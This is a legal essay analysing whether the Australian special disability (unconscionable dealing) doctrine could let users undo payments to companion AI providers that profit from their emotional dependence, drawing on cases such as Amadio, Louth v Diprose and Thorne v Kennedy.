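# The Australian special disability test and companion AI that fosters emotional dependence

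## What the special disability test is and why companion AI raises it

Australian courts can undo a contract or gift when one party could not properly judge their own interests and the other knew it and took unfair advantage. Lawyers call the weaker party's condition a special disability (some judges say "special disadvantage") and the doctrine unconscionable dealing. Courts have used it to protect an old man who sold his farm during a drinking bout and a couple in their seventies who signed a bank's mortgage in their kitchen. In *Louth v Diprose* (1992), Australia's highest court, the High Court, applied it to a man whose disability was emotional dependence on the woman he bought a house for.

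*Louth* raises a question about companion AI, meaning a chatbot that a company designs or markets to act as a friend, partner or confidant over time. If a lonely person relies on such a chatbot for comfort so heavily that the reliance impairs their judgment, and the company that supplies it (the provider) profits, is that the wrong that Australian courts already recognise? Judges developed the doctrine in disputes between people who met, talked and signed things, so the answer depends largely on how well it applies when a user deals with the provider's software.

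### Equity and *Blomley v Ryan*

Unconscionable dealing belongs to equity, the body of judge-made law that stops people from using their legal rights against good conscience. Equity began in the English Court of Chancery, which early on protected heirs who had sold their future inheritances on bad terms because they were poor. The common-law courts asked whether a person had really agreed to a bargain, while Chancery asked whether whoever wanted to enforce it could do so in good conscience.

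Justice Fullagar drew that contrast in the High Court of Australia's *Blomley v Ryan* (1956), the source of the modern Australian test. Timothy Ryan, aged about 78, owned a grazing property called Worrah. In April 1953 a buyer, the buyer's father and a selling agent came to see it. Ryan was sober and asked for either £30,000 or £9 an acre; the witnesses disagreed about which. A week later the father and the agent returned with a bottle of rum and found that Ryan had been drinking heavily for some days. They asked his price again. He said £25,000 and signed the next day. The trial judge accepted a valuation of about £33,450. The deposit was £5, and the balance was due over four years at an interest rate one point below the bank rate.

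The trial judge set the contract aside, and the High Court upheld the decision by two to one. Kitto J, dissenting, noted that Ryan had offered Worrah to a neighbour for about the same sum while still sober, two days after the first visit, so the drink did not obviously explain the price. Although he dissented, later judges usually quote his statement of the principle. It applies when "illness, ignorance, inexperience, impaired faculties, financial need or other circumstances" put one party at a special disadvantage and the other unconscientiously takes advantage of it. Fullagar J's own list included poverty, sickness, age, drunkenness and lack of explanation where it was needed. Neither list mentions loneliness or emotional dependence, but both are open-ended.

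### The guarantee in *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio*

The leading case came 27 years later, in 1983. Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* sets out long extracts from the High Court's five judgments. Mr and Mrs Amadio were 76 and 71. They had come from Italy more than forty years earlier, had little formal education and read English poorly. Mr Amadio was a retired market gardener who had done several land deals, mostly with his son's help. Mrs Amadio had no business experience. Their son Vincenzo was a developer who lived lavishly.

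By early 1977 Vincenzo's building company could not pay its debts. The local bank manager, Mr Virgo, spoke with him daily about which of the company's cheques to honour. The bank honoured cheques to suppliers of building materials, so the company still looked prosperous, and bounced others. The bank had an interest in keeping the company going, because it was the branch's largest customer and its survival suited a finance company that the bank owned. The bank agreed to raise the overdraft limit to $270,000 if Vincenzo's parents gave security, on condition that the limit fell within three weeks to $180,000, which was less than the company already owed. The parents' security would give Vincenzo a short respite and make the bank much more likely to get its money back.

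On 25 March Vincenzo asked his parents to guarantee the company's account, which meant promising to pay its debts if it did not. He told them the guarantee covered about $50,000 and would last six months, though he had not seen the document. Later that day Mr Virgo brought it to their kitchen. It contained eighteen covenants, made the couple liable for everything the company owed or came to owe, and mortgaged an office property they owned. When Mr Amadio said it was only for six months, Mr Virgo corrected him but said nothing about the amount. The couple signed without reading it. The company soon went into liquidation, and the bank claimed $239,830.85 from them.

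The trial judge found for the bank, but the appeal court in South Australia reversed the decision. The Amadios won four to one in the High Court, though only three judges relied on unconscionable dealing. Mason J held that the couple were at a disadvantage because they trusted a son who had misled them to serve his own interests, and that their age, limited English and inexperience had deepened that trust. Deane J, with whom Wilson J agreed, put most weight on their ignorance of what the document said. Both Mason J and Deane J held that Mr Virgo's knowledge counted as the bank's, and that he knew enough to see the problem.

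Gibbs CJ would have released the Amadios on a narrower ground, because the bank had misled them by hiding its unusual arrangements with their son. Without that, he thought, the bank had not used its position unfairly, because it had relied on their son, an experienced businessman, to explain the deal to them. Dawson J would have held them to the guarantee. He considered Mr Amadio "far from ignorant" of business, and thought that if the couple's trust in their son was misplaced, that did not mean the bank had exploited them. Gibbs CJ, Mason J and Dawson J all quoted the same sentence of Kitto J's, but they disagreed about whether a lender takes advantage of people by accepting a ruinous promise from them without asking whether they understand it.

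### Two formulations and five questions

Mason J reduced the doctrine to two stages. First, some condition or circumstance must put one party at a special disadvantage against the other. Second, the other party must take unfair or unconscientious advantage of the opportunity this creates. He chose the word "special" to exclude mere differences in bargaining power. The condition must seriously affect the person's ability to judge their own best interests. Without that limit, the doctrine would reach most consumer contracts, because almost every customer has less bargaining power than the company they deal with.

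Deane J's test is similar and first requires a special disability that leaves no reasonable degree of equality between the parties. The disability must also be evident enough to the stronger party to make it unfair, on the face of things, to procure or accept the weaker party's assent. Once the claimant shows both, the stronger party must show that the transaction was "fair, just and reasonable".

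Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson, in *The Amadio Principle Four Decades On* (2025), note that the High Court has since seen "no real difference" between the two versions. Scholars still dispute how heavy a burden Deane J's last step puts on the stronger party. Ying Khai Liew and Debbie Yu read it as a full burden of proof. Bigwood and colleagues think that the stronger party need only bring evidence to weaken an inference against it, and that the burden of proving the whole case stays with the claimant. If a judge ends a trial undecided about whether a dealing was fair, the claimant wins on the first reading but loses on the second. Brennan J's reasoning in *Louth* supports the second reading.

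The two formulations can be unpacked into five questions, and a claimant who fails on any of the first four gets nothing.

| Question | What a court asks | The majority's answer in *Amadio* |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Which dealing does the weaker party want to undo, and who benefited? | The guarantee and mortgage, which benefited the bank |
| Disability | Could the weaker party judge their own interests in that dealing? | No. They had limited written English, no independent advice and a son who had misled them |
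| Knowledge | Did the stronger party know, or was the disability evident enough? | Yes. The manager knew the telling facts and did not ask |
| Exploitation | Did the stronger party take unfair advantage in obtaining or accepting the deal? | Yes. The bank took the signatures without explaining the risk or ensuring independent advice |
| Remedy | How much of the dealing should the court undo? | All of it, without conditions |

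The usual remedy is rescission, which undoes a transaction and returns each side to its earlier position. The court cancelled Ryan's contract on condition that he repay the £5 deposit. A court can also undo only part of a transaction. Deane J first considered leaving the Amadios liable for the $50,000 they believed they had promised. He decided against it because, with proper advice, they would have asked about the company's accounts, learned the truth and not signed at all.

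The test concerns how a party obtained a transaction, and a bad price is only evidence of that. Fullagar J explained in *Blomley* that a low price can suggest that the seller was in no state to bargain and that the buyer took unfair advantage of that. He added that a poor price is never enough by itself to defeat a contract, and that a claimant need not always have lost by the bargain. Deane J agreed that a transaction may be unfair even where the stronger party gave full value, as when the value goes to somebody else. The Amadios' guarantee did bring an advance of money, but their son's company received it. A provider therefore could not defeat a claim just by showing that its subscription cost no more than its rivals', nor could a user win just by showing that it cost too much.

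The law is less settled on how blameworthy the stronger party must be. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2013), a gambler's claim against a casino, the High Court spoke of victimisation and required proof of "a predatory state of mind". Bigwood and colleagues object that the bank in *Amadio* would hardly have fit that description. Deane J expressly cleared its officers of dishonesty; their fault was to close their eyes to something obvious. The objection is strong and matters for companion AI because a provider may profit from a user's dependence without anyone at the company setting out to prey on that user.

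### Companion AI and its business models

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes companion chatbots as conversational agents built for sustained social interaction, usually with a persistent persona. Examples include Replika, Chai, Nomi and Character.AI. Their providers adapt a large language model, the kind of system used in general chatbots, to maintain a consistent character, express affection and remember personal details. Many also add a customisable avatar, romantic or sexual features, and messages that the chatbot sends unprompted.

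General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini support a wide range of tasks, though people increasingly confide in them too. Legislators have found it hard to distinguish them from companion AI. New York's companion law exempts tools that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help. California's exempts only systems that people use solely for those purposes, so on Fraser and colleagues' reading it appears to cover ChatGPT, while New York's may not. Equity doesn't need to define a product category, so someone who depended on a general assistant could plead the same doctrine. But a provider that advertises friendship would find it harder to claim it had never considered that users might become attached.

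Companion AI providers make money in several ways. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, calls the business "affection as a service". Replika sells subscriptions. Other income comes from in-app purchases, and Figueroa cites a woman who discovered that her husband had spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend. Figueroa worries most about chatbots slipping advertising into what feels like a private conversation, even where the user already pays for access. Fraser and colleagues argue that what users disclose is also worth money to providers and gives them a reason to deepen intimacy and prolong use. They add that companies often market these products to lonely or grieving people.

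This does not put every user under a special disability. In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys note reported benefits for loneliness and mental health. Fraser and colleagues find that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use, and that companion chatbots often supplement human relationships. They also report that users typically know they are not talking to a person. That knowledge would not by itself defeat a claim. Mason J distinguished unconscionable dealing from undue influence, a related doctrine that applies when someone's will is not free and independent. He held that a person can act freely and still be unable to make a worthwhile judgment about their own interests.

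A search of the web and recent news found no Australian decision that applies the test to companion AI. LSJ's *AI chatbots and human rights legal challenges and the path to reform* describes chatbot lawsuits, but they are American and rest on other claims, such as negligence and wrongful death. A Florida mother brought the best-known of them after her teenage son's suicide, and the parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, before any final ruling on the merits. The nearest Australian scholarship concerns contracts made by software. *Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) considers how equitable unconscionability might apply where opaque code makes one party more vulnerable. It then discusses section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law, a statutory prohibition that can cover a business's whole system of conduct.

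Any application of *Amadio* to companion AI is therefore by analogy, and the analogy is uneven. The Amadios trusted their son, and the bank benefited from a trust it had not created. A companion AI provider supplies the thing the user trusts, which makes its position look worse than the bank's. But the Amadios could point to one document, signed on one afternoon in front of a bank manager, whereas a user of companion AI is more likely to have months of small payments and a long conversation with a machine.

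## Finding the transaction and the party who benefits

A user who wants to rely on *Amadio* must identify, in those months of payments and conversation, something that equity can undo. Bigwood and colleagues describe the wrong as moving value away from the weaker party "under the colour of an objectively valid contract or other legally perfected disposition". A disposition transfers a legal right to someone else, as a sale, mortgage or gift does, so the user need not show a bargain. Australian Contract Law's *Louth v Diprose* quotes Brennan J on equity's power to set aside gifts, and the court set aside a gift in that case. But the user must have given or promised something, and the defendant must stand to benefit from it.

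### Payments

The first subscription is easily a transaction. The user promises money, the provider promises access, and a court could cancel the contract and order repayment. An upgrade is also a transaction, because the user makes a second decision and pays more, perhaps for a companion with a longer memory. An upgrade may also be easier to connect with dependence, because someone attached to a character that keeps forgetting them has a reason to pay that a new customer lacks. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers and concluded that subscriptions, memory limits and company control can turn emotional attachment into economic dependence.

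Virtual gifts look most like *Louth*. A user may buy digital flowers as a present for a companion, but a chatbot cannot own property, so in law the user has bought a digital item from the provider. Where the app has its own currency, the user buys credit in one dealing and spends it in a later one. Spending it means giving up credit they could have used differently, but the provider already has the cash. A user who bought $200 of credit before becoming dependent and spent it afterwards would have a harder claim than one who was already dependent when they bought it.

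### Terms of use, data and time

Clicking "I agree" can make a contract even when the app is free. The Amadios paid nothing when they signed, but they took on a liability. A user who accepts terms of use may likewise give up rights, for instance by limiting what the provider owes them if something goes wrong. Setting those terms aside would usually achieve little by itself, because there is no money to return. If the complaint is about one harsh clause, section 23 of the Australian Consumer Law (ACL) is simpler to use, because it makes unfair terms in standard-form consumer contracts void whether or not the consumer has a special disability.

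Permission to use intimate data can be worth more to a provider. Hartley and Mockler, in *'Relationship she might not have had'*, interviewed a married Melbourne man in his sixties, whom they call Adam, about Jona, a companion he created on the app Nomi. Adam had told Jona things that possibly no human knows. When a user confides like this, the provider relies on a permission, normally in its terms of use, to store the secret and perhaps to train models on it. The user granted this permission as a right, so a court could set it aside along with the rest of the contract. The disclosure itself is harder to treat as a transaction, because Australian courts do not generally treat information as property that passes from one person to another. Users also tend to grant the permission at sign-up and confide later, so if the provider later asks for a wider permission, that second grant is the better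 one to challenge.

Time spent with a chatbot does not fit the doctrine at all. It may be worth a good deal to a provider that sells advertising or wants to show investors an active user base. But users have no transferable legal right in their attention, and a court has nothing to order the provider to hand back. Judges have treated this kind of difficulty as important. Hearsay, an Australian barristers' journal, reproduces a judge's reasons for refusing to apply the doctrine to wills as it applies to lifetime gifts. A court can return a lifetime gift to the donor but can return nothing to a dead testator.

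Psychological injury fails for a related reason. Hayley, another Australian whom Hartley and Mockler interviewed, has had a Replika companion for four years, and her support worker said that her mood suffers when it is unavailable. If distress of that kind became an illness, the provider would gain nothing from it, so the illness would not be among what Kitto J in *Blomley* called "the fruits of their wrongdoing", which wrongdoers are to be denied. The user would need another claim for the illness, such as negligence. Hours of use and signs of harm can still be evidence of how dependent the user was when they paid.

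### Who the defendant is

A companion AI is not a legal person, even if it has a name, a face and a voice, so it cannot hold money, make a contract or be sued. Bigwood and colleagues write that exploitation requires "a human 'exploiter'", meaning that it must be an act for which some agent is responsible, not merely an effect. A provider might argue that the whole claim therefore fails, because no employee ever dealt with the user and so nobody exploited them.

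That argument confuses the identity of the counterparty with proof of its fault. A company is a legal person, and the company named in the terms of use is ordinarily the user's counterparty, because it supplies the service and takes the money. The defendants in *Amadio* and *Kakavas* were companies too. Without an employee like Mr Virgo, it is harder to prove what the provider knew, but the user can still sue the provider.

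Other businesses may share in the payment. The Federal Court of Australia's *Valve Corporation v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2017) describes this arrangement on Steam, an online video game store run by the American company Valve. Valve had written only about 26 of the roughly 4,000 games on sale. Outside developers wrote the rest and received a royalty, from which Valve ordinarily deducted any refunds it gave. A customer might have to accept the developer's agreement as well as Valve's.

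Companion apps offered through an app store can have a similar structure. The store may be the seller or may only collect money for the provider, so the user has to read both the store's terms and the provider's to find out who made the sale. A store that takes a commission benefits either way. But it would normally see the user's purchases and not their conversations, so a claim against it looks weak unless the purchases were large enough to be alarming in themselves.

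The maker of the underlying model is further removed from the user than the companion's provider is. Figueroa gives the example of Snapchat's My AI, a chatbot that runs on a GPT model and appears in the user's list of contacts. Snapchat's owner deals with the user, while OpenAI developed GPT. A model maker that charges the provider by use earns more when users talk more, but it has no transaction with them for a court to set aside. If one company both makes the model and sells the companion, it does have a transaction with the user.

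Some platforms also let users create characters for other people to talk to. A creator who receives a share of the revenue benefits from a dependent user's payments, but probably does not know that the user exists. If the creator instead contacted a lonely fan and asked for money directly, one person would be profiting from another's known weakness, and a court could apply *Louth* without having to extend it to software.

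### Dependence that grows after sign-up

Courts judge the disability as it stood when the parties made the transaction. Rostron Carlyle Rojas' *Unconscionable conduct by a beneficiary* (2022) takes a five-part test from an earlier New South Wales judgment, and the test requires a special disadvantage "at the time of entering into the transaction". In 2025, a judge in the same state repeated this requirement in *La Selva v La Selva*, a family dispute described in Mondaq's *Elder wealth transfers and the courts watchful eye*. According to Bigwood and colleagues, current law also requires the stronger party to have the necessary knowledge at that time.

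Dependence on companion AI usually develops after the first payment, so the user has no attachment to exploit when making it. Adam, for example, downloaded Nomi as "an interesting sexual release" and was not looking for a friend. Over some months he came to value the conversation and support more, and after two years he still spoke to Jona a few times a week. His account illustrates this order of events but does not suggest a special disability, and it is largely favourable, since he credits Jona with getting him into therapy. If someone is already grieving or ill when they sign up, however, that condition might itself be a special disability from the start.

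Most claims would therefore have to rest on later payments. *Nitopi v Nitopi* (2022), a decision of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, shows how a court can assess such payments one at a time. A wealthy man with dementia made twelve payments to his youngest daughter between February 2008 and June 2010, worth more than $3 million in total. Leeming (2023), in *Unconscionable transactions*, explains that the trial judge upheld the first six and set aside the last six, because by mid-2009 the daughter should have seen how vulnerable her father was. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling for five of the six, ranging from $50,000 to $360,000, because the evidence did not show that she had known enough about his vulnerability. Only the last payment, of $202,000, remained set aside. By then she knew that a tribunal had found her father lacked the capacity to sign legal documents.

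This method suits later purchases of companion AI, such as upgrades and virtual gifts, because each needs a new decision and a court can look at the user's condition on that date. Steam required customers to accept its agreement again at every purchase. If a companion AI provider used a similar checkout, a court could easily identify each new assent.

It is less clear whether a renewal is a separate transaction. If a plan lapses and the user buys another month, they make a new contract. In *ACCC v CG Berbatis Holdings* (2003), the High Court of Australia examined the renewal of a shop lease as a separate dealing and found nothing unconscionable in the landlords' terms. But those tenants had no right to a renewal and had to bargain for one. With an automatic renewal, the user authorises future charges at sign-up, so the provider can argue that each monthly debit merely carries out the original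 contract. Deane J's test requires the weaker party's assent, and it isn't obvious that a user who does nothing has assented again.

The user's best reply is that each charge buys a new period they were free to refuse, so they choose every month to keep the plan running. This argument is stronger if the provider sends a reminder or changes the price, and stronger still if the companion pleads with the user to stay when they try to cancel. The plan's wording would probably matter a great deal.

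A claimant could also avoid the timing problem by arguing that a provider acts unconscionably if it keeps money after learning of the dependence. Bigwood and colleagues collect remarks from the New South Wales Court of Appeal, including in *Johnson v Smith* (2010), *Nitopi* and *Wakim v Senworth Capital* (2024), suggesting that the doctrine can reach someone who passively keeps the benefit of a completed transaction after discovering the other party's disadvantage. Leeming also reads *Nitopi* as meaning that a child may act unconscionably by keeping even an unsolicited gift. The wider law of equity offers some support, since the Federal Court of Australia's *Unconscionability*, a paper by its former chief justice James Allsop, lists "unjust retention of property" among the kinds of conduct that equity condemns.

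Bigwood and colleagues disagree with this wider view. They think a court should judge the stronger party's conduct when it obtained or accepted the benefit, and that keeping the benefit is wrongful only if obtaining it was. The Supreme Court of New Zealand took a similar position in *Gustav v Macfield* (2008), but the High Court of Australia has yet to settle the matter. Even under the wider view, a user would have a stronger argument over a costly virtual gift than over a month of conversation they have already had. Nitopi's daughter gave nothing in return for the money, whereas a provider that keeps last year's subscription fees can answer that it supplied a year of service.

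### Providers outside Australia

Replika is an American app, and a provider's terms may specify foreign law and foreign courts. Australian users can still rely on the ACL against many such companies, largely because of a case about video game refunds. Valve, which is based in Washington State, told Steam's customers that its fees were not refundable. The ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, sued Valve for misleading them, because the ACL guarantees a refund in some circumstances regardless of the contract. The trial judge agreed and imposed a $3 million penalty.

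On appeal, the Full Federal Court treated the contracts as most closely connected with Washington law but held that the ACL's consumer guarantees still applied. Valve argued that section 67, which overrides certain foreign-law clauses, implied an exemption for contracts that really were foreign. The court found no such exemption and read the section as one of several that stop suppliers from avoiding the guarantees. It also held that Valve had made its misleading statements in Australia, where customers read them, although it had uploaded them in Washington. The ruling became final in April 2018, when the High Court refused Valve permission to appeal (Jones Day, *Game Over*, 2018).

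A companion's messages also reach the user in Australia, so a court could well reach the same result as in *Valve*, although that case was not about unconscionable conduct and the court stressed that where conduct takes place depends on the kind of claim. If a court instead found that the conduct took place abroad, section 5(1)(g) of the Competition and Consumer Act would still apply most of the ACL to a company that carries on business in Australia. The court in *Valve* thought that Valve did, but did not need to decide the point. Valve had no staff or offices in the country, but it had about 2.2 million Australian accounts, owned servers there that were worth US$1.2 million when new, and paid tens of thousands of dollars a month to house and power them. A small provider with a few thousand Australian subscribers and no equipment in the country would have a stronger argument that it does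 not carry on business there.

The High Court of Australia read section 5(1)(g) broadly in *Karpik v Carnival plc* (2023), a class action over a COVID-19 outbreak on the cruise ship *Ruby Princess*. AGS's *High Court finds in favour of broad extraterritorial operation of unfair contract* (2023) explains that section 23 applied even to a contract made outside Australia, and that a clause choosing foreign law or foreign courts could not displace it. The court held that a class action waiver was unfair, partly because passengers had to click through several links to read it. It also refused to halt the American passengers' claims in favour of the Californian courts.

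Both decisions interpret a statute. Section 5(1)(g) does not help a user who relies on equity alone, and a foreign-law clause might then lead the court to apply another country's rules on unfair bargains. An Australian user suing a provider in California may therefore do better to plead a breach of section 20 of the ACL. That section prohibits conduct in trade or commerce that is unconscionable under judge-made law, which includes the *Amadio* doctrine, and section 5(1)(g) applies to it as it does to section 23.

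## When emotional dependence counts as a special disability

Whether a user relies on equity or section 20, a court will ask whether they were under a special disability when they paid. The best authority for treating emotional dependence as a special disability is *Louth v Diprose*, in which the High Court decided by six to one that Louis Diprose, a practising solicitor, could recover a house he had bought for Louth. Courts have since compared Diprose with other claimants who said that love impaired their judgment.

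### The house at Tranmere

Diprose met Louth at a party in Launceston, Tasmania, in November 1981, according to the extracts published by Australian Contract Law. His second marriage was about to end, and so was hers. They slept together twice in the first year and never again. He wrote her love poems, and in 1982 he proposed, but she refused. That August she moved to Adelaide, short of money and hoping for help from her sister. He moved there six months later. When he went to her home, another man answered the door, and her brother-in-law, Mr Volkhardt, then told Diprose that she did not want to see him.

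In July 1983 she telephoned to say she was depressed, and they had lunch. She told him she might sleep with him occasionally if he didn't hassle her, but she wanted no commitment. She did not give him her telephone number until November. After that he visited regularly, bought her jewellery, a television and a washing machine, and paid household bills he found lying around.

Louth and her children were living at low rent in Volkhardt's house at Tranmere. After Volkhardt separated from Louth's sister in September 1984, he remarked that perhaps Louth should pay more or put her name on the housing list, because she couldn't assume she would live there forever. But Louth told Diprose that she was under pressure to leave and would kill herself if she had to go. She had already told him about harming herself and shown him scars. In May 1985 Diprose agreed to buy the house for $58,000 and, because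 she insisted, put it in her name. Grossi (2018), in *Love as a Disadvantage in Law*, quotes the letter he sent her on the day of settlement: "You are now the proud owner of the same." He did not list the house among his assets when he made a will in 1986.

Little changed for three years. In August 1988, she let him stay for a few weeks while he waited to move into his new home. They quarrelled, and he asked her to transfer the house to him and pay rent. She refused, and he sued.

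The trial judge, King CJ, thought Louth was a calculating witness who was prepared to tailor her evidence. He described Diprose as "a strange romantic character" who was utterly infatuated with Louth and emotionally dependent on her, and found that this was obvious to her. He also found that she had manufactured an "atmosphere of crisis" about the house when there was no real crisis, and that her conduct "smacked of fraud".

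Those findings survived two appeals. Dawson, Gaudron and McHugh JJ mainly explained why an appeal court should respect findings that depended on how the two had come across in the witness box. The other three judges in the majority said more about the disability. Mason CJ inferred it from the gift, which was so improvident that he could explain it only by a dependence that made Diprose "disregard entirely his own interests". Brennan J thought the relationship "so different in degree as to be different in kind" from ordinary courtship. Deane J held that the disability went beyond infatuation and included Diprose's extraordinary vulnerability once he believed that the woman he loved faced eviction and suicide unless he paid. Deane J distinguished this from a case in which love merely leads someone to make an imprudent gift.

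Diprose therefore won both because his attachment had displaced his judgment about his own interests and because a false emergency put pressure on him through that attachment when he had to decide. The judges did not have to say whether the attachment alone would have been enough.

### A contested story

Toohey J, dissenting, would have let Louth keep the house. In his view, she had made her position clear and held out no false hopes, while Diprose kept seeking her out. Buying the house was Diprose's idea, he took plenty of time over it, and as a solicitor he must have understood what he was giving away. Toohey J did not think the evidence supported the finding that Louth had manufactured a crisis. He accepted that Diprose was emotionally involved with Louth, but not that he was "emotionally dependent upon her in any relevant legal sense".

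In *Storytelling and the Law* (1994), the legal scholar Lisa Sarmas attacked the account of the facts given by the trial judge, King CJ. As Grossi summarises the argument, he adopted and reinforced a stereotype of women as either manipulative or manipulated. Grossi adds that the facts, which the court read as love, would support a case of stalking and harassment. Diprose followed Louth to another city after she had refused to marry him, and turned up at her home uninvited. On that reading, Louth was putting up with a man who would not leave her alone, and his presents were part of the harassment.

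This is a strong criticism of how the judge chose between two witnesses, but a weaker one of the legal rule. Even a reader who sympathises with Louth has to explain the difference between what Volkhardt said and what King CJ found she had told Diprose. The High Court has also since applied the same idea to an old man who depended on his nephew and to a woman who depended on her wealthy fiancé, so the rule is not limited to cases involving a scheming woman.

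The criticism does show that whether a judge finds emotional dependence can depend heavily on whom the judge believes. This may be less of a risk in a claim about companion AI, because the provider may have every message on file, whereas Louth and Diprose disagreed about what they had said to each other in May 1985. But a transcript cannot settle how far the user's judgment was impaired. King CJ called Diprose's behaviour "bizarre", and some judges might describe devotion to a chatbot the same way, with less sympathy.

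### Dependence without deceit

Six years later, in *Bridgewater v Leahy* (1998), the High Court of Australia found a special disability even though nobody had lied. Bill York, a Queensland grazier with four daughters, regarded his nephew Neil as the son he never had. Neil had spent nearly all his working life on the family's land. In his 1985 will, York gave Neil an option to buy his pastoral interests for $200,000, when the land alone was worth almost $695,000. In 1988, the year before York died aged 85, they agreed that Neil would buy much of the land immediately for $150,000. A solicitor drew this up as a sale at the full value of $696,811, with a deed forgiving the other $546,811. The solicitor had a doctor confirm that York was of sound mind, but did not suggest independent advice. When one of the daughters protested, York defended the deal, saying Neil had "stuck with me through thick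 and thin".

Three of the five judges held that the deed could not take full effect, even though York knew what the land was worth. Burns, in *The Equitable Doctrine of Unconscionable Dealing and the Elderly in Australia*, explains that they found York's disadvantage in his emotional dependence on Neil. York's firm wish to keep the holdings together did not change their conclusion, and they pointed out that Neil had proposed the sale. Gleeson CJ and Callinan J dissented because they saw no ground for relief. The trial judge had thought that independent advice would probably have changed nothing.

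Burns also records a good deal of academic criticism of *Bridgewater*. Anthony Duggan called the case "borderline" because the majority did not make clear what York's disadvantage was. If it was simply his relationship with Neil, the claim resembles undue influence, which the lower courts had rejected. If the judges inferred it from how bad the bargain was, they drew an inference that courts are usually reluctant to draw. The criticism is fair, and a user would be unwise to rest a claim on *Bridgewater* alone. But the decision means that a claimant can succeed without proving a false crisis like the one in *Louth*.

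### When infatuation was not enough

Burns found that lower courts tended to apply the doctrine strictly to older claimants, even though the High Court had read it broadly. These lower courts were also strict with two men who had parted with houses for women they loved.

In *Xu v Lin* (2005), as Grossi recounts, Xu, 57, sold his Sydney house to Lin, a 31-year-old sex worker, and never asked her to pay for it. He had been her client since 1997. She had written in a card that she still wanted to marry him. He agreed in evidence that the sale was a way of expressing his love, and he hoped they would live together. Each had a lawyer. Barrett J found that Lin did not have the feelings she expressed, and had expressed them at Xu's request as "part of the service she provided". The judge let the sale stand because Xu was not dependent on Lin, had engineered the transaction himself and dealt with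 her on an equal commercial footing.

A companion AI provider would certainly cite this case, because its customers also pay for a service that comes with expressions of love. The user can reply that Barrett J found no dependence in this case but did not hold that paid affection can never create it.

The second claimant did persuade a trial judge, but the Victorian Court of Appeal reversed the decision in *Mackintosh v Johnson*, as Melbourne Property Law's *Are there any recent cases about unconscionable conduct and infatuation in 2013?* (2013) reports. Grossi supplies the facts. Johnson, a long-divorced man of 73, had a relationship of about two years with a woman of 45. He lent her $175,000, later declared $125,000 of his advances to be a gift, and paid $480,000 for a house for her. She told him in a note that she couldn't give him what he wanted and that he kept pushing for it. He based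 his case on his age, his loneliness, his desire for a companion and his recovery from heart surgery. The trial judge found that his infatuation had become an obsession and clouded his judgment. The appeal judges thought this set the "bar too low". In their view, the law does not rescue people from "mere folly", and Johnson could afford his generosity and was not emotionally dependent on her.

Grossi approves of the change. Grossi argues that the court in *Louth* treated love as an affliction, when most people see it as one of the main goods in life, and assumed that love and money belong apart, when people have always mixed them. That is a good reason not to equate attachment with disability. Someone who enjoys a companion app and spends money on it is doing something fairly ordinary. But the argument doesn't help much with a person whose attachment stops them from weighing anything else.

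### Knowing better and signing anyway

The High Court of Australia's decision in *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) is the most useful one for an emotionally dependent person. Ms Thorne, aged 36, met Mr Kennedy, a 67-year-old property developer with at least $18 million, on a website for potential brides, and moved to Australia to marry him. Ten days before the wedding, when her family had already arrived and her dress was made, she learned what was in the agreement he wanted her to sign. She would get nothing if they separated within three years, and $50,000 if they separated later without children. An independent solicitor urged her not to sign, and Thorne understood the solicitor to mean that it was the worst agreement she had ever seen. Kennedy had said there would be no wedding without it. Thorne signed it, and after the wedding she signed a nearly identical one.

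All seven judges set both agreements aside for unconscionable conduct. The trial judge had found that if the relationship ended, Thorne would have "No job, no visa, no home, no place, no community". She also loved Kennedy and wanted a child with him. Gordon J thought Thorne understood the agreements and freely chose to sign them, but that her circumstances left her unable to make a rational judgment to protect her interests. Gordon J also thought the solicitor's advice did not save the agreements, and that Thorne's signing despite it underlined how serious her disadvantage was.

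Like Thorne, Johnson had insight, at least once he had read Mackintosh's note. The two cases differ in what each person stood to lose by refusing. Thorne would have lost her home and her right to stay in the country, while Johnson would have lost the company of a woman who was already trying to leave.

Illness and grief have been easier to establish as special disabilities than love. baron + associates' *Exploiting a person's special disability* (2018) describes *Fisher-Pollard*, in which a widow gave property to her son while she was grieving, confused and in the early stages of dementia. She had no independent legal advice, and the court held that the son had acted unconscionably. In *Nitopi*, the case of the father's twelve payments, Leeming writes that the father was on any view under a special disadvantage by November 2009, when he scored 12 out of 30 on a test of mental function and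 could not name the hospital he was in.

A claimant does not have to be that ill. Mondaq reports that in *La Selva v La Selva* (2025), Silvana La Selva had become frail after her breast cancer returned, and was in residential care by early 2022. Before she died, more than $1.3 million left her bank accounts, largely for the benefit of Angelo La Selva, his wife and their daughter. The court undid the transactions, and the claim did not require proof that Silvana lacked legal capacity. A user of companion AI could likewise be able to run their own life and still be under a special disability. However, a user's attachment to a chatbot may not leave the medical records that Silvana's condition would have.

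### The facts that matter

The cases suggest a working list of facts that may point to a special disability. None is decisive, and as Burns notes, several weaknesses can combine into a special disability when no single one would be enough.

| Fact | How courts have treated it | What it might look like with companion AI |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | It helped Thorne, who relied on Kennedy for everything. Johnson's loneliness was not enough | The user confides in nobody else |
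| Grief | It counted in *Fisher-Pollard*, together with confusion | The user was recently bereaved when they paid |
| Illness | It counted in *Nitopi* and *La Selva*. Recovering from heart surgery did not help Johnson | Medical records from the time show impaired judgment |
| A pressing crisis | It was central in *Louth* and *Thorne* but absent in *Bridgewater* | The user pays to avoid losing the companion |
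| Independent advice | Its absence counted in *Fisher-Pollard*. Xu had a lawyer. Thorne's claim was stronger because she could not act on the advice she got | A friend or therapist warned the user, who paid anyway |
| Insight | It counted against Diprose for Toohey J but did not defeat Thorne or the York family | The user knows they are spending too much |
| Ability to walk away | Thorne had very little. Xu and Johnson had plenty | The user has tried to cancel and failed |
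| Size of the payment | Diprose gave up a large part of his property. Johnson could afford his gifts | Spending is high for the user's income |

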